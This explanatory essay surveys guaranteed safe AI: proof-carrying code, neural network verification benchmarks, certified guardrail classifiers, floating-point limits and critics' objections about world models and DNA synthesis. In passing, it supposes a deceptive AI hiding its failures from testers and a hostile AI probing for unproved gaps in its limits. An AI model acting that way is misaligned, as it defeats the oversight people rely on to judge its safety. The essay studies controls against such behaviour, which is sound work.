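# Neural network verification and guaranteed safe AI: what the proposals need proved, and what critics say can be

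## What the proposals want proved, and about what

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping powerful AI systems under control by mathematical proof. Developers today judge a system mainly by asking it test questions and estimating from the answers how often it misbehaves. Before a powerful system acts on the world, proponents want a proof that it will stay within stated limits, or at least a proven upper bound on the probability that it won't.

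Two papers set out most of the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argued that powerful AI should run only as software with a machine-checkable proof of its safety, on hardware that can run nothing else. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name and a common framework. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote that position paper too, as did Ben Goldhaber. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber recalled that several of the co-authors saw how far their separate agendas had converged when they met at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. David Dalrymple also wrote the founding thesis of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

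The proposals rest on formal verification, which means proving by logic or mathematics that a system meets a precisely stated property in every case the property covers. Testing a sorting program on ten thousand lists shows only how it handles those lists, while a proof covers every possible list. But someone must first state the property exactly, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the property "the output is in ascending order", so the property must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

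Proofs are attractive for AI because they could cover cases that testing misses. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes an evaluation as a finite set *Q* of prompts together with a sample of the model's answers. A bad answer reveals a problem, but finding none gives little confidence, because users will try prompts outside *Q* and will build the model into larger programs that no evaluator tried. Dalrymple would prefer a statement that, for every starting condition *C* in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability that events take an unsafe course from *C* is at most *p*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, also told The Cognitive Revolution that a deceptive system might hide its failures from testers, and that a sufficiently powerful one would change the world that the testers had sampled.

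### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checker can verify it mechanically, line by line. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, splitting a theorem into two halves reduces the search from 2^(2n) candidates to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is a reduction from about a trillion candidates to about two million. Even so, blind search fails for proofs of any interesting length, and provers of every kind depend on good guesses about what to try next.

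Checking a proof takes little computation. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared finding and checking proofs to searching a haystack, where it is much easier to confirm that something is a needle than to find the needle.

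Because of this asymmetry, nobody has to trust the prover. Even a brilliant, hostile AI can search for the proof, as long as a small program that people understand checks it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but never the proof-checker. People still have to trust the checker, the machine that runs it and the statement being proved. The checker can confirm that the proof establishes that statement, but it cannot establish that the statement is the one people needed proved.

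In 2023 the weak point of the proposals was finding proofs. The best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite came from a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems, but they expected AI to soon find proofs about programs faster than people could. That result is now out of date and their expectation looks right, so the difficulty has shifted to deciding what to prove.

### Four things a safety proof can be about

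If an AI system helps run a power grid, "we have proved it safe" could mean several things, some of them much harder to prove than others.

The proof could be about the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what the network does. In this approach, called neural network verification, the proof would show that the network's command keeps the grid within limits for every sensor reading in a stated range. One such proof covers all future commands in response to readings in that range, but the prover has to reason about the trained network itself.

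The proof could instead be about a single output, such as tonight's switching schedule. The prover shows that this schedule overloads no line. How the AI produced the schedule doesn't matter, so the neural network can remain opaque. But each new schedule needs a new proof, and there must be time to find it before anyone acts on the schedule.

A third possibility is to prove something about a program that the AI has written. For example, the AI writes a grid controller in ordinary code, someone proves the code correct, and the controller then runs without the AI. Like a proof about weights, this proof covers every input in its range, but computer scientists built their verification tools for this kind of program.

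Proofs can also be about hardware. For example, a proof might show that a chip or a circuit breaker will not act on any command that lacks a valid certificate. This would make the other proofs binding by preventing an operator or an intruder from running something unproved, but it would not show whether the AI itself is any good.

The first three proofs need to cover more than the AI's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple points out that a specification limited to these can express adversarial robustness, roughly that small malicious changes to an input do not flip the answer, but cannot express any physical kind of safety. For example, a proof that no power line is overloaded requires a mathematical description of the grid, because the claim is about the lines, not just the AI's outputs.

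### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro mainly want proofs about programs and hardware. Their central component is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The owner of a machine publishes the specification, and whoever supplies a program, human or AI, must also supply a proof that running it will satisfy that specification. The machine checks the proof before running the program. George Necula, who proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, intended it for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to whatever society requires of a powerful AI, now that machine learning can discover proofs too complex for people to write.

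The machine must be equally trustworthy, so they add provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet a formal specification. Their examples range from a lock that opens only for the correct key to a GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs) that will not execute code without a proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal condition before allowing a physical action. It might sit in a drone, a factory or a DNA synthesiser (which critics have singled out). Meta-contracts govern how people may change these contracts, for instance by a precisely defined vote.

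The proposed path to safety has three steps. First, AI discovers algorithms and knowledge. Second, AI implements them as proof-carrying code. Third, a global industry standard requires makers of powerful hardware and operating systems to ensure that their products run only code that carries a proof of its compliance, with stricter requirements for greater risks. The highest priorities are nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run AI and the factories and supply chains behind them. The regime would resemble drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic.

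They want proof because, they argue, no intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible. A superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem to a sound checker, just as it cannot build a perpetual motion machine. They also argue that proof is the only safe basis. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, and computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that way.

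The logic is valid, but it establishes less than the slogan suggests. In principle, one can examine every state of a finite machine, and the record of that examination is a proof. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof may therefore exist that nobody can find or that is too long to write down. A system may also be safe without a known proof. Tegmark and Omohundro concede this about infrastructure, but they reply that people would then have to act on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture.

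Tegmark spoke of harm being impossible according to the laws of physics. A proof about code shows that something is impossible for the machine as described, and this holds for the real device only if the description is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and the challenge problems at the end of their paper include bounding the error from treating a physical object as a computation, and proving that a device will detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it. Both problems were open when they wrote.

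### Getting the knowledge out of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed proof-carrying code will generally not be a neural network, a view they call controversial. They write that the inner workings of language models appear "far too messy" for easy formal verification, so they would use networks for discovery rather than in the deployed code.

They think this sacrifices little. In their view, networks are special because gradients can train them through small, continuous improvements, whereas a search through possible programs would have to make blind jumps. After training, that advantage no longer matters, because the network is one kind of massively parallel computation and they think conventional software could do the same work about as fast.

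There are two ways to transfer what a network has learned into code. A language model can write the code directly, much as a physicist who learned to catch balls through years of practice can write down the law that governs their flight. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that putting all its tacit knowledge into code may take human-level intelligence, in which case the method would become available only after AI was already dangerous. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network computes its answers by analyzing its weights and internal activity. Researchers in this field usually want to understand or diagnose a model. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and want automated tools to extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as code that a prover can handle.

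By December 2023, Tegmark could describe a toy example from his work with Ziming Liu. They trained a small recurrent network to add binary numbers, then used a fully automatic procedure to extract the learned algorithm as Python code. They put the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those far outside the training data.

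The addition example is neat, but it is about as favourable a case as one could pick, because addition has a short algorithm and a specification that nobody disputes. It cannot settle whether a language model's skills also reduce to compact programs. Tegmark expected that most of a large model's parameters would turn out to store facts, leaving a small algorithmic core as the part worth proving things about. If that is wrong, turning the network into code may be the hardest step in the plan.

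### World model, specification, verifier

The later position paper does not depend on that step. Its Definition 3.1 counts a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof certificate that others can audit. The definition allows a single world model and specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over several.

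Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the world model in this framework should be thought of as separate from the AI. It is therefore different from any "world model" a language model may have learned. People write the specification in terms of this separate model, and the verifier uses the same model for its checks. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can handle its output.

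*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Level zero means no explicit world model, no specification or no quantitative guarantee, and a system that scores zero on any of the three cannot meet the definition of guaranteed safe AI. The world model scale starts with black-box simulators and moves up through causal models that human experts have audited. Its highest level requires a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds, without relying on a particular model. Higher levels of specification come closer to a complete statement of what people want in every context. The verifier scale runs from informal testing to formal proof.

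A proposal can qualify as guaranteed safe without reaching the top verifier level. Dalrymple places the machine-learning work in the Safeguarded AI thesis at verifier levels 7 to 9. These levels include sound bounds, which the true probability of failure cannot exceed if the world model is right, and estimates with only an asymptotic guarantee, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. An asymptotic estimate converges on the right answer as computation grows without limit, but it may be far off when someone has to decide. "Guaranteed safe" can refer to either kind of guarantee, so it helps to check which one a proposal offers.

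Ammann and Goldhaber both allow for a small risk of failure. Ammann compares the goal to civil engineering. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state a tiny, calibrated probability that a given bridge will fail under a given load. Goldhaber imagined the same for a power grid, with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance that the AI's plans leave the permitted range.

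A limit on the probability of failure, such as one in a million, is incomplete unless it specifies what it covers, such as a single plan or a year of operation. If the limit applies to each plan and the system issues a million plans a year, the limits add up to 1 for the year, which guarantees nothing. If failures are independent and each plan is exactly at its limit, the chance of at least one failure in the year is about 63%. A limit of one in a million for the whole year would be an excellent guarantee.

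### An example: translating code

The parts fit best in code translation, the paper's Example 4.1, where an AI system rewrites a program in another programming language. The world model can be very small, because it has to describe little more than the formal meaning of the two languages. The specification is that the new program behaves as the old one does on every permitted input, and the verifier looks for a proof of this.

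Suppose a Python program halves whole numbers and rounds down, and an AI translates it into C using C's ordinary division. The two programs agree on positive numbers, so a tester who tries only those will find nothing wrong. But Python rounds −7 divided by 2 down to −4, while C drops the fraction and gives −3. An attempt to prove the programs equivalent therefore fails, and can produce −7 as a counterexample. The AI revises its translation and tries again, and only a version with a valid proof goes into use. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so some correct translations will be rejected, which takes extra time but does no harm.

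Nobody has looked inside the AI at any stage. The certificate covers only whether the translation behaves like the old program, so any security hole that shows in the old program's behaviour will also be in a faithful translation.

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one sceptic of the wider agenda agreed that checking outputs improves safety where it is feasible, as when an AI must formally verify that its code does not leak information through side channels, but doubted that purpose-built world models would extend such checks much beyond what conventional tools can already check. A defender replied that useful proofs often need only a narrow model. For example, one can prove a cryptographic protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, and prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the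 earth's climate.

### Which routes need a verified network

Code translation suits a gatekeeper, a checking system that lets an AI's output take effect only if it passes verification. The term comes from Dalrymple, whose version is more elaborate and uses frontier AI throughout. Some models help experts build the world model and the specifications. Others search for proofs, and a formally verified checker examines the certificates they produce. A further training process turns a powerful model into a neural network with "high verifiability". This network then acts in the world, running a grid or allocating mobile phone channels.

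One of the best-known gatekeeper designs needs proofs about a neural network, because a controller that issues commands many times a second leaves little time for a proof about each command. A single proof about the controller covers them all. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA has since moved the money once meant for fine-tuning models to other work, but anyone who wants a network to control a physical system directly still needs such proofs.

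Tegmark and Omohundro's route doesn't require proofs about a neural network, because the network is no longer part of the system when it runs. Code translation doesn't either, because the proof is about the translated code. Evidence that large networks resist verification would therefore badly damage proposals that need proofs about the network itself, but barely affect these two. Avoiding network verification is harder for systems that must perceive their surroundings. A checker that vets a self-driving car's manoeuvres needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from a neural network that processes camera images. Even a flawless proof about braking distances then depends on that network detecting the pedestrians.

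## Can the neural network itself be verified?

Neural network verification means proving a statement of the form

for every x in X, the property P holds of f(x),

where f is the function that the trained network computes and X is a set of inputs. A verifier tries to prove the statement or to find a counterexample, meaning an x in X whose output violates P.

The verifier has an exact description of the network f. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed function to the result (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Verification is difficult because these simple steps can combine in so many ways.

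### A network with two neurons

Suppose someone needs a proof that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. A person can see that f(x) is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to prove the bound from the weights.

One technique, bound propagation, works layer by layer to compute limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in the set. The form that needs the least computation uses intervals. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5, because the calculation does not account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same x and so cannot both reach 1 at once.

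Linear bounds keep that connection. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting the line in place of each neuron gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the claim, because the x cancels. A method called CROWN carries such lines through all the layers of a network. It also needs a line below each ReLU, and any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 will do. If the slopes are 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on f is x, which goes down to −1. Equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. A refinement, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound it can.

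The verifier can also split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is off and f(x) = x. If x is negative, the first is off and f(x) = −x. In each case, even interval arithmetic can prove that f(x) is at most 1. Branch and bound combines the two ideas by computing bounds, splitting where they are too loose, and repeating.

All these methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Branch and bound can also be complete, meaning it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Bound propagation alone is incomplete and may return "unknown" for a true property, as the intervals did here. Interval bounds also loosen quickly as networks get deeper. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used intervals for some intermediate steps of CROWN on networks that classify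 handwritten digits. This loosened the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### The cost of splitting

Splitting f produced two cases. In general, each ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one by one. Each network in ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has 300 neurons. Good bounds can rule out most of the combinations, but this isn't guaranteed.

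In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and proved that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete. Their proof converts a logical formula into a network whose inputs, each between 0 and 1, stand for the formula's true-or-false variables. A counterexample to the property being verified exists exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies the formula. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which no known algorithm can do. For this reason, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness and keep soundness.

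NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verification in practice has improved a great deal since 2017. The first attempts to prove the ten ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

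### What verifiers could do in 2026

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly by having Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

A 94% success rate sounds close to finished, but the entrants vote on which benchmarks count, and nearly a third of the problems (1,080) concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The range of networks is wide:

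| Network | Parameters | What may vary in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 state variables |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 flight variables |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every colour value, by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 colour values |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | from a single pixel to the whole image |

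VGGNet-16 accounts for only 18 problems, and a proof about one pixel covers very little of what the network does. The vision transformers are more relevant because language models are also transformers. The α,β-CROWN team cut the vision transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them verifiable.

Even when a tool's algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. In the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner did so once.

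Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers this way for the competition. One was built to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. It classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66%. For a classifier built to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Dalrymple's original plan for a network with "high verifiability" would have required a much better trade-off between accuracy and verifiability.

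Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two GPUs, which cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU for a very wide network with a single hidden layer and 4 GB of weights. But in complete verification, the weights take up little of the memory. One digit classifier had 1.5 MB of weights, while the adjustable slopes for its thousands of subproblems filled about 1.5 GB. On the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks, they proved a robustness property without splitting it into subproblems. The proof took 4.6 GB on one GPU, and dividing the weights between two saved no memory.

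Those 4.6 GB were used on a network with fewer than four million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, has about 2,000 times as many. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Bound propagation alone works on larger networks than complete verification does, but it proves nothing if the bounds are too loose. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers eight versions of it on 44 networks, the largest with millions of neurons.

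Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, said in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification, but that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". He said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what the tools can usefully handle. The 2026 results support his view for proofs about a whole language model.

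### Why language models are a different kind of problem

More memory and better bounds would not be enough, because for a language model it is unclear what X and P should be.

For images, the input set X is easy to define. If every colour value in a photograph can change by up to 1/255, every point in the resulting set is a picture that looks the same to a person. Text has no equivalent set, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning.

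X could instead be all texts up to some length. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 strings of length ten. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. They propose translating a simple transformer into a weighted automaton, an older kind of mathematical machine that computer scientists know how to analyse. Their translation needs a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With the same vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10^18 entries. They have not tried the method on a real transformer.

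Another option is to work with the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, since numbers, unlike tokens, can be changed slightly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They certified, for example, that a given attention head (a component that decides which earlier words to draw on) keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers change slightly. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads as detectors of repeated words. Under tiny perturbations, one kept attending most to the same word in every test sentence, while Zhang and colleagues could certify the other in only 1.7% of cases.

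However, the larger perturbations they used moved the numbers only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the set contains no text that anybody could type except the original sentence. The results that cover several layers also depend on an error term that the team estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. The team calls these results sound, and a search for counterexamples found none, but sampling does not prove a limit on the error.

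The property P is also hard to define. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. The same is true of "harmless". Researchers therefore prove properties they can define, above all robustness to small changes in the input. But a robust classifier can still be wrong, because it may give the same wrong answer for an input and everything close to it.

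### Certifying a guardrail's last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, came closer to a property that people care about. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's traffic for harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and fed them 10,000 toxic texts. For each text, they recorded the numbers that reach the classifier's final layer, then drew a box around them. They wanted to prove that the classifier flags every point in the box.

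The final layer computes one weighted sum, so this proof is easy. If coordinate i ranges from l_i to u_i and has weight w_i, the lowest possible sum is

w_1 times l_1 or u_1, whichever gives less, plus the same for every other coordinate, plus a constant.

If this lowest sum is above the threshold, the whole box is safe. Interval arithmetic failed on f because x appeared twice, but here each coordinate appears once, so the answer is exact. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

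For all three classifiers, every box failed verification because some point inside it scored below the threshold, even when the team drew several smaller boxes. These failures are less serious than they seem, because nobody can turn such a point back into a text, and there may be no text that produces it. The team then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic examples, which gave probabilistic certificates. At the threshold that best separated toxic from benign texts, certified coverage was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

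These certificates leave out almost the entire network, including the billions of weights that turn a text into the final layer's input, so they cannot show that a new toxic prompt will land in the certified region. For Llama, only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back fell inside the single box. "Harmful" here also means only "similar to these 10,000 examples". The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP have the same gap, because the verified network takes its input from a much larger, unverified language model.

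### Floating-point numbers

Another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections applies to small networks too. Verifiers generally treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. He said that if a proof assumes real numbers, its conclusions are "completely irrelevant".

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound the exact function a network represents and still fail to bound what the deployed network computes. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 is rounded to 2^24, so computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, while subtracting 2^24 from 2^24 before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. Running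 the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it would still analyze a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

VNN-COMP has had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would score. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to be exactly within its limits and stopped rejecting one tool's proof because of another's borderline counterexample, though they concede that their reference computation also rounds.

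The gap is real, but "completely irrelevant" goes too far. The function f involves no rounding beyond that of its input, since changing a sign, comparing with zero and adding zero are all exact. For a small network, an engineer can calculate a limit on the rounding error in advance and require a proof with a larger margin. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a way to get proofs that hold in deployment, but neither remedy makes a large model easier to verify.

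### Where network verification helps guaranteed safe AI

The proponents knew about the hardness results. Clark Barrett co-wrote both Reluplex and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Tegmark and Omohundro chose to avoid verifying networks altogether. Network verification still has smaller uses, some of them important.

Small controllers are the obvious candidates for verification. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks with between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters that predict how to run a power grid at a given level of demand. The designers attached a second part to each network that calculates how badly the prediction breaks the grid's rules, such as the maximum flow on each line. The verifier must show that the violation stays within a tolerance for every demand in a small range. In effect, the second part is a small world model, and the verifier checks it and the controller together.

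The world model may itself contain learned parts. For the 275-parameter quadrotor benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team trained a small ReLU network to imitate the aircraft's motion and verified the controller against that network. ARIA's revised thesis calls for a modelling language that can include neural networks, because the systems ARIA hopes to certify will contain them.

The most promising job is checking neural certificates. A neural certificate is a trained function whose checked properties imply that a controlled system is stable or safe. The function f from earlier can serve as one. Suppose a controller halves the state of a system at every step, so that the next state is x' = 0.5x. Then f is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step away from zero:

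f(x) − f(0.5x) = 0.5|x| > 0.

A function like this is called a Lyapunov function, and it shows, without any simulation, that the system settles at zero.

The difference f(x) − f(0.5x) is also a small ReLU network, so a network verifier can check it. Because the difference is zero at x = 0, the verifier leaves out a narrow strip around that point and checks only states where |x| is between 0.01 and 1. By splitting on the sign of x, it shows that f falls by at least 0.005 per step there. Since f starts at 1 or less, the state must come within 0.01 of zero in at most 198 steps, though it actually takes at most seven. A further check shows that no step leads back out of the strip. These results apply to the equation x' = 0.5x and don't establish whether the real system obeys it.

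Finding such a function by hand may be infeasible for a real controller. But AI can train one, and nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier checks the result. Proofs are attractive for the same reason, since checking one is easier than finding it. ARIA is betting on this approach for systems where a direct proof about a neural controller may be infeasible.

So far the checked examples are small. VNN-COMP's set of neural safety certificates covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A national power grid has far more variables. The checker is also still a large piece of GPU software, not the short, trusted program that the proposals call for. When it reports a property as proved, the competition does not require a proof that anyone else could check. Ladner and colleagues list that as a longer-term goal.

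## Do the world model and the specification support the guarantee?

The certificate for x' = 0.5x guarantees nothing about a real system that multiplies its state by 1.1 at every step, and every proof about a world model has the same weakness. Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, focuses on this weakness. Nora Ammann, who answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), considered the essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk the two most substantive critiques.

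### What the Mars lander's proof covered

Dickson's first objection is that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to the physical machine that engineers deploy. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software errors account for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Roughly half of those missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

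Dickson also wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Omohundro replied in the discussion below the essay that the known laws of particle physics and gravity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Another participant objected that engineers don't derive friction or the freezing of water from those laws, but use approximations suited to each problem and calibrate them with measurements. Both can be right, because even if the laws are complete, a guarantee needs a chain of approximations from the laws up to the machine, with a limit on the error at each link. Tegmark and Omohundro listed that chain among their open problems.

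A proof's usefulness also depends on how detailed the world model is. Omohundro brought up the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. A reader pointed out that the power sources in a circuit diagram never fail, so a proof at that level is trivial, while a proof from basic physics is infeasible. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures in general. He wants them to bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

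### Cells, brains and springs

Dickson argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one "minimal cell" of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data on its starting state, and those data are missing. When Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

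These numbers rule out proof by exact simulation, but there are other kinds of proof. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, so the displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. That limit holds forever, without any simulation, and the only starting information it needs is an upper bound on E. A sceptic answered that brains are unlikely to have such neat shortcuts. Whether a given threat has one has to be settled case by case, and the two sides argued longest about DNA synthesis.

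### Four claims about DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence the user supplies. One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than anyone had made, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes synthesisers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". A machine can meet that requirement by checking each order against a list of prohibited sequences, without a model of the human body.

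The texts also contain the stronger claim. In Example 4.7 of the same paper, the goal is an AI that can verify whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". The world model in that example is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that a biochemical design AI would produce no design unless it was "provably safe for humans". Dickson read these passages correctly. Hatfield-Dodds was referring to the second when he said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

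Omohundro has since described a more modest proposal in a comment on Ammann's reply. He wrote that he and Tegmark had assumed the machine would make only sequences on a whitelist, which a biosafety board might approve. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 wording, but it is much more practical.

Ammann defends an intermediate version. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would model every pairing of a protein it codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly reject some gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. It would also miss other routes to harm, such as toxic substances, which Example 4.7 also covers, and sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson mentions.

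| What the machine must provably do | Source | What the proof must model | Which objections apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse listed pathogens | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, on specifications | The list and the machine | The machine may differ from the one in the proof |
| Make only approved sequences | Omohundro's later comment | The approval check and the machine | The same |
| Refuse viruses that could enter human cells | Ammann | Pairs of proteins, and the machine | The same, plus complexity on a smaller scale |
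| Keep the risk of any harmful use below a bound | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Example 4.7 | Human biology, what users do, and the machine | All of Dickson's |

Neither of the first two versions establishes that the sequences it lets through are harmless. That judgement stays with whoever writes the list.

### Leaving things open in the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates the objection that the world is too complex to model. It first answers that a model can include its own uncertainty. Nobody can model people both accurately and transparently, so the paper suggests modeling them nondeterministically. The model lists the actions a person might take but gives them no probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every listed case.

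Suppose a pedestrian stands 6 metres from the path of a self-driving car that needs 2 seconds to stop. If the model allows any walking speed up to 2.5 metres per second, the pedestrian can cover at most 5 metres in that time, so the car can stop in time whatever the pedestrian decides. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It can be accurate without being exact, and it doesn't need complete starting data, which answers part of Dickson's objection.

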